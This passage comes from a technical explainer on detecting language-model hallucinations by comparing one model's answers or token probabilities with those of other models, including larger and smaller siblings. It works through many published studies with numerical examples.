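| 3: Brooks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine scores within the target add up to 5, which gives an average of 0.56 and a distance of 0.44. The nine scores between the models add up to 2.2, which gives an average of 0.24 and a distance of 0.76. One of these scores is only 0.2 because an answer that just names Rea doesn't imply anything about an album.

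The contrast is sharper with all ten answers from each model. The target named Brooks nine times and Rea, the correct answer, once. If matching answers score 1 and all others 0, then 9 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 82 of the 100 pairs within the target match, so the distance is 0.18. Between the models, only the target's one Rea answer matches the checker's ten, so 10 of the 100 pairs match and the distance is 0.90. With the entailment model's scores, the distances were 0.183 within the target and 0.922 between the models. This second distance is close to its maximum, even though the false answer looks fairly safe by self-consistency alone.

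If the checker were always right, the average in the cross-model matrix would be the share of the target's answers that are true, and the distance would be the target's error rate on that question. A real checker makes errors, so the distance only estimates that rate.

### The limit of self-consistency

Xue and colleagues also tested whether a different rule could detect false answers more accurately from the target's own answers alone. They trained a small neural network to predict from the self-consistency matrix whether the target's answer was false, and measured its AUROC on separate data. Such a network can learn a wide range of rules for turning a matrix into a score, so its AUROC estimates the best that any rule could do. They compared the network with five published rules, including semantic entropy and the average distance, for three target models on TriviaQA and SQuAD, another set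 of factual questions. The best published rule came close to the network for all six combinations of model and dataset.

The network's score is only an approximate ceiling, because a network trained on limited data may miss a rule that works better. The ceiling also applies only to repeated answers to one question. Reworded questions, as in *SAC3*, can reveal information that the matrix doesn't contain.

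When the researchers gave the network the cross-model matrix as well, its AUROC clearly improved. This happened even with some checkers that were weaker than the target. A simple weighted average turned out to do almost as well as the network:

score = (1 − λ) × distance within the target + λ × distance between the models.

With λ = 0.5, the question about the singer scores (0.183 + 0.922) / 2 = 0.55, about three times its self-consistency score. The best λ depends on the pair of models, and finding it requires a set of questions with known answers. For a weaker checker, the best λ is somewhere in the middle of the range.

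With Llama-3-70B as the checker, a version of the method that uses less computation raised AUROC by about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and by 0.07 on Natural Questions, averaged over the target models. Only two of the 20 combinations of target and checker tested were sibling pairs, Llama-2 13B checked by Llama-2 70B and the reverse.

### Splitting the score into two parts

The score of Hamidieh and colleagues uses nearly the same ingredients. Let S be the average similarity among the target's own answers, and let C be the average similarity between the target's answers and those of other models. Then:

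- aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − S
- epistemic uncertainty = S − C
- total uncertainty = (1 − S) + (S − C) = 1 − C

The epistemic part is the gap described earlier, S − C. In the singer example, if only exact matches count, S is 0.82 and C is 0.10. The aleatoric part is then 0.18, the epistemic part 0.72 and the total 0.90. Because S cancels out, the total is the average disagreement with the other models. It is the same quantity as the cross-model distance of Xue and colleagues, except that it covers several checkers and normally uses embeddings to measure similarity.

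These definitions don't fully match the usual meanings of "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Suppose a target has never learned someone's birthday and gives ten different false dates, none of which the checkers repeat. Each answer matches only itself, so S is 0.1 and C is 0. The formula puts the aleatoric part at 0.9 and the epistemic part at only 0.1, although the whole problem is missing knowledge. The epistemic part detects errors that the target repeats, but detecting errors that vary also requires the aleatoric part.

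The main experiments used each of the five unrelated models mentioned earlier as the target in turn. Self-consistency used ten answers from the target, while total uncertainty used two from each of the five models, also ten in total. The table gives the average AUROC over the five targets for six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Self-consistency (1 − S) | Epistemic part (S − C) | Total (1 − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
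| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| HotpotQA, questions combining several facts | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA, a conversation about a text | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA, popular misconceptions | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |
| XSum, news summaries | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |

The total beats self-consistency on every task in the table, but on TruthfulQA the gain is small and the result is still near chance. The researchers used only the first 100 questions of each dataset, so differences of a few points for a single model could easily be luck.

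Drawing more answers from the target didn't close the gap. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, 20 answers from the target gave an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the model, while one answer from each of the five models gave between 0.84 and 0.93. Using an entailment model instead of embeddings to compare the answers on TriviaQA raised the AUROC of the total for all five targets, in one case from 0.815 to 0.885.

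The test was repeated on SimpleQA with two larger commercial models. Using total uncertainty raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not much better than guessing. Both models are now well behind the leading ones.

### Questions with several right answers

When a question has many right answers, two models can differ without either being wrong, and the score then raises a false alarm.

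Subtracting C from S removes some of these false alarms. Suppose two models are asked to name a French composer, and each is equally likely to name any of the same five. Any two answers then match about a fifth of the time, whether from one model or both. S and C are both about 0.2, so the epistemic part is about zero, as it should be. But the total is 0.8, which would set off an alarm at most thresholds.

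The subtraction doesn't help if each model repeats a different correct answer. If the target always says Debussy and the checker always says Ravel, S is 1 and C is 0, so the epistemic part is 1, its maximum, even though both answers are right. A confident fabrication that the checker contradicts every time gets the same score. The answers alone don't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to know whether the question allows more than one answer.

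Summaries raise the same difficulty. On XSum, the epistemic part had an average AUROC of 0.527, barely above chance. Adding it to self-consistency still raised the average from 0.603 to 0.707, but most of the gain came from the weaker target models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the five at this task, the epistemic part alone scored 0.31, well below chance, which means the other models disagreed more with its good summaries than with its bad ones.

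Differences in ability probably explain much of that result. A judge model marked 48% of Qwen's summaries as correct, but only 12% to 20% of the other models'. When Qwen was right, the others were usually wrong, so their disagreement with Qwen was a false alarm. Something similar happened on GSM8K, where each question has only one right answer. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate model, and adding the other models' answers lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626.

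Both cases fit the broader finding by Hamidieh and colleagues that disagreement is a better guide on datasets where the models tend to get the same questions right.

The figures for summaries are also less reliable than those for trivia. The judge graded each summary against a reference, so it could count a sound summary as an error for emphasizing different points.

### Checking a long answer sentence by sentence

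A biography of several paragraphs may contain thirty true statements and one invented one. The invented statement barely changes a single similarity score for the whole text, and the score can't show where it is. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) describe Finch-Zk, a system that compares long answers piece by piece.

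Finch-Zk collects ten other answers to the same request, partly by rewording it. By default these come from four models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. A program then splits the target's answer into sentences. Another model, the judge, compares each sentence with each of the ten answers and decides whether that answer supports the sentence, contradicts it, or doesn't contain enough information to tell.

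Support scores 0, silence 0.5 and contradiction 1. The sentence's score is the average of the ten results, with contradictions weighted 4, support 2 and silence 1. A sentence that scores at least 0.67 counts as contradicted, and a single contradicted sentence marks the whole answer as false.

Suppose six answers contradict a sentence, two support it and two are silent. The score is

(6 × 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 × 0.5) / (6 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 25/30 = 0.83,

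so the system flags the sentence. With these weights, two contradictions are enough if the other eight answers are silent, but it takes six if the others all support the sentence. If all ten are silent, the score is 0.5 and the system doesn't mark the sentence as contradicted. An invented detail can therefore escape simply because no other model brings up the subject. This matters for siblings in particular, since a smaller model's answer may be much less detailed than a larger one's, as Mayne noticed with Curie.

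In an example from the paper, the target model wrote a short biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. One sentence said that Lamport was born in New York City in 1941 and received a doctorate from Berkeley in 1972. The doctorate was actually from Brandeis, but the rest of the sentence is correct. Finch-Zk flagged that sentence and passed the other ten.

Since that sentence contains several claims and only one is false, it might be better to split it into individual claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring claims with scoring sentences, using methods based on the consistency of sampled answers. Scoring claims generally worked better. Simply testing whether each sampled answer implies the claim did as well as more complex scores, or better.

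Goel and colleagues tested Finch-Zk on FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT answers in which people had marked the false sentences. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100 that is high only if both are. They mainly compared Finch-Zk with SelfCheckGPT, an older method that checks each sentence against several answers from a single model.

| Method | F1 for sentences | F1 for whole answers |
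|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, with answers from Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.8 | 62.0 |
| Finch-Zk, with answers from Claude 4 Sonnet only | 48.5 | 62.0 |
| Finch-Zk, with answers from four models | 49.2 | 65.1 |
| Finch-Zk, with answers from four models and a different judge | 53.3 | 76.3 |

All four rows compare ChatGPT's text with text from other models, because even the SelfCheckGPT test drew its comparison answers from Claude. The table therefore can't show how much a checker adds to self-consistency. It does show the gain from using several checkers instead of one, which is small, at 0.7 points for sentences and 3.1 for whole answers. Replacing the default judge, Claude 3 Haiku, with Llama 4 Scout added 11.2 points for whole answers, so for long texts the model that compares the answers may matter more than the models that supply them.

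Having the judge work sentence by sentence also made a large difference. When it compared whole answers in one step, it caught only 32% of the false answers, against 53% in the standard version, and F1 for whole answers fell from 65.1 to 46.5.

Even so, a flagged sentence is weak evidence of an error. In the standard version, only 46% of flagged sentences were false. Flags on whole answers were much more reliable, with a precision of 84%. FELM also includes mathematics and reasoning problems, so these figures don't measure fabrication alone. None of the models that supplied comparison answers is a sibling of ChatGPT.

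### Pooling answers from several models

The methods described so far test one model's answer against the others. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) instead treats all the models equally. It pools their answers, takes the most common one as the result, and calculates semantic entropy over the whole pool.

For the question about the singer, the target alone gives nine votes for Brooks and one for Rea, an entropy of 0.33. Adding the checker's ten answers changes the count to nine for Brooks and eleven for Rea. The entropy rises to 0.69, indicating more doubt, and the majority answer is now correct. But the score applies to the question, not to either model's answer, and it would be the same if all twenty answers had come from the target.

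Till and colleagues formed teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters. Each team gave about 40 answers per question, divided evenly among its members. The researchers compared each team's AUROC with that of its best member, which gave the same number of answers on its own. They called a team strong if its members averaged at least 70% on a separate exam, and evenly matched if the standard deviation of their exam scores was at most 5 points.

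| Teams | Share that beat their best member | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and evenly matched | 92% | +1.8% |
| Strong | 81% | +1.2% |
| Evenly matched | 68% | +0.9% |
| Random | 8% | −4.0% |

Random teams do badly against their best member because weaker members often give wrong answers to questions that the others get right, which raises the entropy of true answers. This is a hard comparison, since a user may not know in advance which member is best. Most random teams (72%) did better than their middle-ranked member.

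Strong models may gain more because their guesses are less random. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model that lacks a fact tends to settle on one plausible answer and repeat it. Semantic entropy misses this kind of error in a single model. They present this explanation as a hypothesis and didn't test it directly.

Near-unanimous agreement was more trustworthy across several models than within one, even when pooling lowered AUROC. In one team of weaker models, the pool's AUROC was 0.663 and its best member's was 0.690, yet a larger share of the pool's low-entropy answers were correct. A user who wants a small set of very reliable answers might therefore prefer the pool.

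Siblings of very different sizes are unlikely to make an evenly matched team. For example, the 3- and 14-billion-parameter Ministral models are 15.7 points apart on TriviaQA, which would be too far apart for the standard used here. The pool of 15 included some siblings, such as the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, but the published results don't separate teams by family.

The tests also provide fairly little evidence about fabrication, because they consisted of multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. *Teaming LLMs to detect and mitigate hallucinations* (2025), a summary from Cambridge Consultants, the company behind most of the work, adds that the team hadn't yet tried the method on the strongest models of the time.

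Pooling is particularly weak on obscure facts. If only one member has learned the answer and several others share the same false one, the majority outvotes the correct member. The entropy may also be low, which makes the false answer look reliable. Till and colleagues propose giving more weight to stronger or more confident models, but leave this for future work.

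## What can the larger model's probabilities reveal about the smaller model's answer?

A larger model can score its smaller sibling's answer without writing its own, which comparing written answers would require. A program joins the question and the answer into one text, runs the larger model over it, and looks up the probability that the larger model gives to each token in the answer. Because the whole text already exists, the larger model can process all the tokens at once, in a single prefill, instead of one after another.

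If the larger model assigns a very low probability to part of the answer, the smaller model may have invented that part. Gorbett and Jana give an example in which Llama-3-8B, asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, answered 1942 instead of 1941. Qwen2.5-7B, an unrelated model used to check the answer, gave "1942" a low probability.

### Perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana summarize the checker's probabilities in two ways. Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable the checker finds the target's exact words:

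perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the checker's probability for each token, given the question and the answer so far. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when the checker is certain of every token. If the checker gives each token a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5.

Cross-model entropy is the entropy of the checker's next-token probabilities, averaged over the target's answer and computed here with natural logarithms. It measures how uncertain the checker's prediction is at each position, whichever token the target wrote there.

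Suppose the target answers "In 1942." and the tokenizer splits this into three tokens: "In", "1942" and the period. The table gives made-up probabilities for a checker that has learned the right date.

| Position | The checker's probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First word | "In" 0.80, "The" 0.19, "Late" 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Year | "1941" 0.95, "1939" 0.04, "1942" 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Punctuation | period 0.90, comma 0.10 | 0.33 |

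The target's three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.01 and 0.90. Their product is 0.0072, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.0072, or 5.18. The entropy is the average of the last column, 0.36. The next table compares these results with those for the true answer, and with those from a checker that hasn't learned the date and spreads its probability evenly over ten years, including 1941 and 1942.

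| Answer | Checker | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1941." (true) | Has learned the date | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| "In 1942." (false) | Has learned the date | 5.18 | 0.36 |
| Either | Guesses among ten years | 2.40 | 1.06 |

The larger model's perplexity detects a specific false token, such as a wrong year, when that model has learned the true one. Its entropy doesn't detect this error, because entropy at the year depends only on the text before it. Entropy rises when the larger model hasn't learned the fact. A smaller sibling usually won't have learned it either, so its answer is probably a guess. For a one-token answer, cross-model entropy measures only the larger model's uncertainty about the question, whatever the smaller model answered.

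Neither measure detects an error that both models make. If the checker also gives "1942" most of its probability, both scores are low. A single model's low perplexity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broad class of Transformers, the design behind most language models. If such a model predicts at least one text accurately and confidently, there must be another text that it predicts wrongly despite having very low perplexity on it.

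### Why a shared tokenizer helps

Sibling models usually share a tokenizer, so the larger model can score the exact tokens the smaller one produced. An unrelated model may split "1942" into "194" and "2" where the smaller model produced four separate digits. It can still score the answer with its own tokens, but the two models' probabilities can't then be compared token by token.

A vocabulary mismatch matters most for methods that compare both models' probabilities at each position. *Persona-judge* (2025) notes that standard speculative decoding, a method for speeding up large models, assumes that the two models have the same vocabulary. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) mostly compared models with their larger siblings but also used the unrelated DeepSeek-V3 to check Qwen3 models. This required a mapping between the two vocabularies, which added noise at each position.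 The main pattern remained, but some finer differences seen with a sibling as checker disappeared.

### How well the scores separate true from false

Gorbett and Jana tested both measures with seven models: Gemma-3 270M, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B, Llama-3 1B and 8B, Mistral 7B, and OLMo-3 7B. They formed up to 15 pairs per benchmark, each with a checker at least as accurate as the target. The target answered up to 2,000 questions per benchmark, once each, at temperature zero. The table shows mean AUROC over all the pairs. Only two pairs were siblings (Qwen2.5 0.5B checked by 7B, and Llama-3 1B checked by 8B), so the averages mostly describe unrelated models.

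| Benchmark | Target's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA, with documents | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, without documents | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Perplexity helps most on MMLU, where it beat the target's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. The targets often picked a wrong option confidently, so their own probabilities were a poor indicator of error. Each MMLU answer is a single token, which probably explains why cross-model entropy does much worse than perplexity there.

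On TriviaQA, which is better evidence about fabrication, the checker adds almost nothing on average. Without documents, the target's own entropy is the best of the three scores. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) may help explain why. It tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, and measured how concentrated each model's probabilities were at the first meaningful token of its answer. This measure did as well as comparing ten sampled answers by meaning, or slightly better. On short trivia questions, the target's probabilities at that token therefore already reflect much of its uncertainty. Gabriel and Wang note that the method is limited on confident falsehoods and long texts, where a second model would be most useful.

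The checker also needs facts that the target lacks. On TriviaQA with documents, perplexity worked better the more accurate the checker was relative to the target, with a correlation of 0.63. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral 7B, an unrelated model whose accuracy was within one point of its own, AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

### One wrong step in a long calculation

The GSM8K scores are low partly because four of the 15 pairs have Gemma-3 270M as the target. That model solved only 5% of the problems, and perplexity was close to chance on its answers. Without those pairs, the average for perplexity rises from 0.62 to 0.66, which is still weak.

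Averaging over a long text hides a single error. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the larger model gives each a probability of 0.9, so the perplexity is 1.11. If one token is instead a wrong number to which the larger model gives a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 1.15. A correct solution with slightly less predictable wording, where every token has a probability of 0.85, has a perplexity of 1.18 and looks more suspicious than the wrong one.

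Scoring only the final number didn't fix this. In a separate test with eight pairs, AUROC averaged 0.618 for the final number and 0.663 for the whole solution. A likely reason is that the checker scores the final number with the target's working already in its context. If the working contains "12 + 9 = 23", a final answer of 23 is no longer improbable.

A checker that writes its own answer isn't misled in this way. Gorbett and Jana also tested this approach, scoring each answer by whether it matched the checker's. On each benchmark, they averaged AUROC over the pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points. The mean was 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.76 on MMLU, and 0.78 and 0.79 on the two versions of TriviaQA. On MMLU and TriviaQA, matching was at least slightly better than either prefill score. Using a prefill instead saves a lot of computation on long solutions but almost nothing on a one-letter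 answer.

Another approach is to keep the scores for each position instead of averaging them. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats a model's 20 highest token probabilities at each step as a time series and trains a small network to recognize the patterns that accompany errors. The network matched or beat a text-based detector about 30 times its size. Unlike cross-model perplexity, this method uses a model's probabilities for its own text and needs labeled examples for training.

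### Asking the checker outright

A more obvious method is to show the checker the question and the target's answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. This also needs only one prefill. In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, the method performed close to guessing, with 0.52 on MMLU, 0.51 and 0.53 on TriviaQA with and without documents, and 0.60 on GSM8K. It averaged 0.46 on a second GSM8K run with eight pairs. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3 1B, the result was 0.64 in one run and 0.46 in the other, so the details of the setup seem to matter a great deal.

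On MMLU, the checkers' token probabilities carried information about the right option that their "Yes" or "No" verdicts on the same answers didn't reflect. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a model that can't solve a problem can't judge a solution to it either. That may be true of arithmetic, but it doesn't explain the verdicts on MMLU.

Older models had a similar weakness when judging their own answers. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, asked models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 along with each multiple-choice answer. For Llama 2 70B, the stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.55 over 12 datasets, compared with 0.74 for the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. GPT-4's stated confidence reached only 0.65, partly because it gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions. Studies cited in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal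 Abstention* (2024) also found that asking a model to verify its own answers worked less well than sampling several answers.

Shrivastava and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's stated confidence with the probability that Llama 2 70B, an unrelated and weaker model, gave its own answer. When GPT-4 could skip the questions with the lowest confidence, its average accuracy was 80.5% using its stated confidence and 82.1% using Llama's probabilities, compared with 73.5% for skipping at random. Because Llama never saw GPT-4's answers, its probabilities indicated which questions were hard rather than which answers were false, as cross-model entropy does on a one-token answer.

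The poor results from asking outright may not apply to much stronger checkers. No checker in Gorbett and Jana's experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models are better at answering questions about a text. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) asked models a related question, whether a passage supported a given sentence. GPT-3's text-davinci-003 did this well, but its smaller sibling Curie couldn't do it reliably.

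### True answers in unexpected words

Perplexity depends on the exact words, so it can't distinguish a false statement from a true one in unexpected wording. In the example about the war, suppose the target had answered "Late 1941." instead of "In 1942." This is true, since the United States entered the war in December 1941. But the checker gives "Late" a probability of only 0.01. If its other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity is 4.89, nearly as high as the 5.18 for the false date. Only a threshold between those two values would flag the false answer without also flagging the true one.

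Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this weakness and say that it affects entropy less. In the example, entropy is still 0.36 for "Late 1941.", because the checker's probabilities were no more spread out. Their tests also limited the problem by capping answers at 5 tokens on MMLU and 8 on TriviaQA, which left little room for variation in wording.

The problem is much worse in longer texts. Manakul and colleagues had scored one model's answers with another's probabilities three years before Gorbett and Jana, who believed they were the first to do so. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and graded all 1,908 sentences by hand. They then had LLaMA-30B, an unrelated model, score the passages. The table shows the correlation between each score's ranking of whole passages and the human grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

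| Score for a passage | GPT-3's own probabilities | LLaMA-30B's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average improbability of the tokens | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Average entropy | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Improbability of each sentence's least likely token, averaged | 0.58 | −0.23 |

GPT-3's own average improbability was more than twice as good a guide as LLaMA's. As in the example about the war, LLaMA's entropy was a better guide than its average improbability. Looking only at the least likely token in each sentence (the last row) should help to find a single wrong name or date, and for GPT-3 it worked about as well as the average. With LLaMA the correlation was negative, so the passages it ranked as most suspicious tended to be the more accurate ones. Two other checkers, GPT-NeoX and OPT-30B, performed near chance. Manakul and colleagues attribute these poor results to differences in writing style, which can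 make even common words improbable to another model.

Siblings probably write more alike, but they still differ enough for the problem to remain. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, that had both learned to imitate a model larger than either. The smaller model read 7.6 million tokens that the 32-billion-parameter model had written, the reverse of the arrangement in this section. Wherever the smaller model's top choice differed from the written token, the researchers had the 32-billion-parameter model finish the sentence from the smaller one's choice, and a third model judged whether the meaning had changed.

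The siblings' choices differed at 10.8% of positions, but the difference changed the meaning at only 4.9%. The rest were differences in wording, such as "let us" for "let's". On general questions, the choices differed at 20.2% of positions and the meaning changed at 9.7%. Even a change in meaning isn't necessarily an error, because the changed sentence can still be true.

### Acceptance and rejection in speculative decoding

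Many systems already have a larger model score a smaller sibling's tokens, though for speed and not to find errors. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens, usually no more than seven, and the larger model reads the draft in one prefill. (Papers on this method call the larger model the "target".) If the larger model gives a token probability p and the smaller model gave it q, the program accepts the token with probability

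min(1, p/q).

At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and takes a token from the larger model instead. The small model then drafts again from there. The resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as if the larger model had written it all, but is produced faster because the larger model can accept several tokens in one prefill.

Gorbett and Jana describe cross-model perplexity as the same idea applied to a whole answer, since both use the larger model's probability for each token. The rule for accepting tokens also divides that probability by the smaller model's, which perplexity ignores. If the smaller model gives "1942" a probability of 0.60 and the larger model gives it 0.01, the program accepts the token once in 60 times. It would reject "Late" just as often if the two models gave that word the same probabilities. A rejection shows that the larger model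 would probably have written something else, which may be a different fact or just a different word.

In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) found that such rejections are common even in correct text. When Llama-3.1 8B drafted for its 405B sibling, the larger model rejected many tokens in answers that were entirely correct, in one case after only two tokens. When GPT-4o, a better writer than the 8B model, supplied the answers, the 405B model still accepted only about two tokens on average before the first rejection. When the siblings swapped roles, the 8B model accepted slightly fewer tokens than the 405B model had. The 405B model also rejected a substantial share of the tokens in summaries written by Wikipedia's human editors.

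The larger model has more information about errors than its probability for the token shows. Bachmann and colleagues made the 405-billion-parameter model begin an answer with the claim that the capital of France is Berlin, and it continued with "just kidding, it's actually Paris". They concluded that the model's internal activations reflect an error once it has processed the false token. They collected 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and marked by hand where the mistakes occurred. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether each token was correct.

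With this classifier deciding which tokens to accept, the pair ran up to nine times as fast as the large model alone and largely matched its quality on standard tests. The researchers didn't measure how well the classifier detects fabrication. It requires labeled mistakes and access to the larger model's activations, which providers of commercial models don't usually offer.

### Long answers and snowballing errors

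In a long answer, a model continues from text that includes its own invented claims, which can lead it to invent more, an effect researchers call snowballing. Chakrabarti studied this in three model families, Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3, and concluded that errors snowball faster in bigger models. A Claude model split the answers into factual claims and searched the web for support for each one. The table covers the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of open-ended prompts. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the first two.

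| Model | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | False claims at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The conclusion depends on measuring the rise relative to the starting rate, which is low for large models. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model makes fewer errors than its smaller siblings at both the start and the end.

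A false claim raises the chance that the next claim is false by about as much in the larger model as in the smaller one, though the larger model makes fewer false claims. Chakrabarti measured this in answers that contained both true and false claims, to avoid merely comparing easy topics with hard ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a claim was false 48% of the time after a true claim and 68% after a false one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The difference is about 20 points for both models, although the ratio between the two rates rises from 1.4 in the smaller model to 1.7 in the larger.

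None of these figures involve a second model. To look for the cause, Chakrabarti had a larger sibling read the answers and measured a gap at each token:

gap = ln(target's probability) − ln(checker's probability).

If the target gives "1942" a probability of 0.60 and its larger sibling gives it 0.01, the gap between their log probabilities is ln 60, or about 4.1. A large positive gap means that the target gave the token a much higher probability than its sibling did. A statistical model sorted the tokens into three states by the size and variability of the gap, without using true or false labels.

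When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked its siblings of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, 42% to 46% of the tokens in false claims fell into the state with the largest gaps between the two models, compared with 25% to 27% of the tokens in true claims. The resulting AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, about as good as cross-model perplexity on MMLU. If 35% of an answer's tokens belong to false claims, roughly the rate for the 8-billion model, just under half of the tokens in that state would come from false claims. Chakrabarti presents the states as describing the gap between the models, not correctness.

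The larger sibling may still help with errors that the target's own uncertainty misses. At the first false claim in an answer, the target's entropy jumped but fell halfway back within a token, while the average gap took about three tokens to fall halfway back. False claims that directly followed another false claim were nearly four times as common as those that started a run, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. Chakrabarti didn't test whether the gap detects these later errors better than semantic entropy does, and the larger sibling scores them with the same false text in its context, so it may miss them too.

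Another experiment used the larger sibling's probabilities to adjust the target's while the target was writing. Where the larger model gave a token a high probability and the target gave it a lower one, the program changed the target's probabilities for the next two tokens, making tokens with unusually large or small gaps less likely while keeping the average gap the same. This cut the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. For Qwen3 14B, the rate fell from 22% to 9%. These are best-case results because Chakrabarti chose the most successful setting for each model after the tests. Four of the six tests also used only 20 to 23 answers. The results suggest that some disagreements between siblings mark points where an answer starts to go wrong, even though a large gap at a single token is weak evidence that the token is false.

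## Can the smaller model check the larger one?

Checking a large model with a smaller sibling takes little extra compute, but it is harder than the reverse. The smaller model often disagrees because it lacks the relevant knowledge, not because the larger one has fabricated something. In the earlier worked example, only 32% of the alarms were justified when the smaller model checked the larger one, compared with 92% when the larger model checked the smaller one.

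### When a large gap marks knowledge

In Chakrabarti's tests, larger models checked smaller ones, and tokens with a large gap between the target's log-probability and the checker's were more often part of false claims. When the larger model is the target, a large gap can instead be a sign that the claim is true, because such gaps often appear where only the larger model has learned something.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used this to write better text. Their program favors the tokens with the largest value of

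ln(larger model's probability) − ln(smaller model's probability).

"Contrastive Decoding: Open-ended Text Generation as Optimization" paired models with their smallest siblings, such as OPT-13B with OPT-125M, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. In one example, the larger model favoured repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The method chose "1961" because the smaller model gave it a much lower probability still. A disagreement check with the same two models would have flagged that correct year as suspicious.

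The gap is also unreliable on its own. In the same example, the nonsensical continuation "NetMessage" had the largest gap. The larger model gave it a probability of only 3 in a billion, but the smaller model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower. By contrast, both models gave the correct ending of the word "unicorn" a probability of about 99%, so its gap was almost zero. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the larger model's top choice. Human raters preferred the resulting texts for coherence 2.6 times as often as texts from a standard sampling method. The study didn't measure factual accuracy, so the "1961" example only illustrates the method and doesn't show that it gets more dates right.

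A study of memorization provides firmer evidence. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes an attempt to find passages that GPT-2 XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, had memorized from its training text. The researchers had the model write 200,000 passages in each of three ways and ranked them by several scores. For each combination of method and score, they took 100 highly ranked passages, searched for them on the web, and had OpenAI look for them in the training data.

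One score was GPT-2 XL's perplexity. Two others compared the model's log-perplexity with that of a smaller sibling, on the theory that the sibling had too little capacity to memorize rare passages. The table shows how many of each 100 passages were memorized.

| Score | Ordinary sampling | High temperature at the start | Started from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL's perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
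| Compared with the 117-million-parameter sibling | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with the 345-million-parameter sibling | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with a file compressor | 59 | 46 | 67 |

The smallest sibling gave better results than the middle one each time. The compressor, which has no knowledge of the world, found the most memorized text overall, but much of it was common material such as license terms and news headlines. The siblings were better at finding rare content. They found 13 and 10 random-looking strings, such as identification codes, while the compressor found one.

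These results show why a small model has trouble checking a larger one, although memorized text isn't always true. If GPT-2 XL has correctly memorized a phone number from one web page, its smaller sibling will give that number about as low a probability as an invented one. The table below illustrates this with made-up probabilities for the year in an answer.

| Situation | Larger model's probability | Smaller model's probability | Gap |
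|---|---|---|---|
| Both have learned the year | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Only the larger has learned it | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
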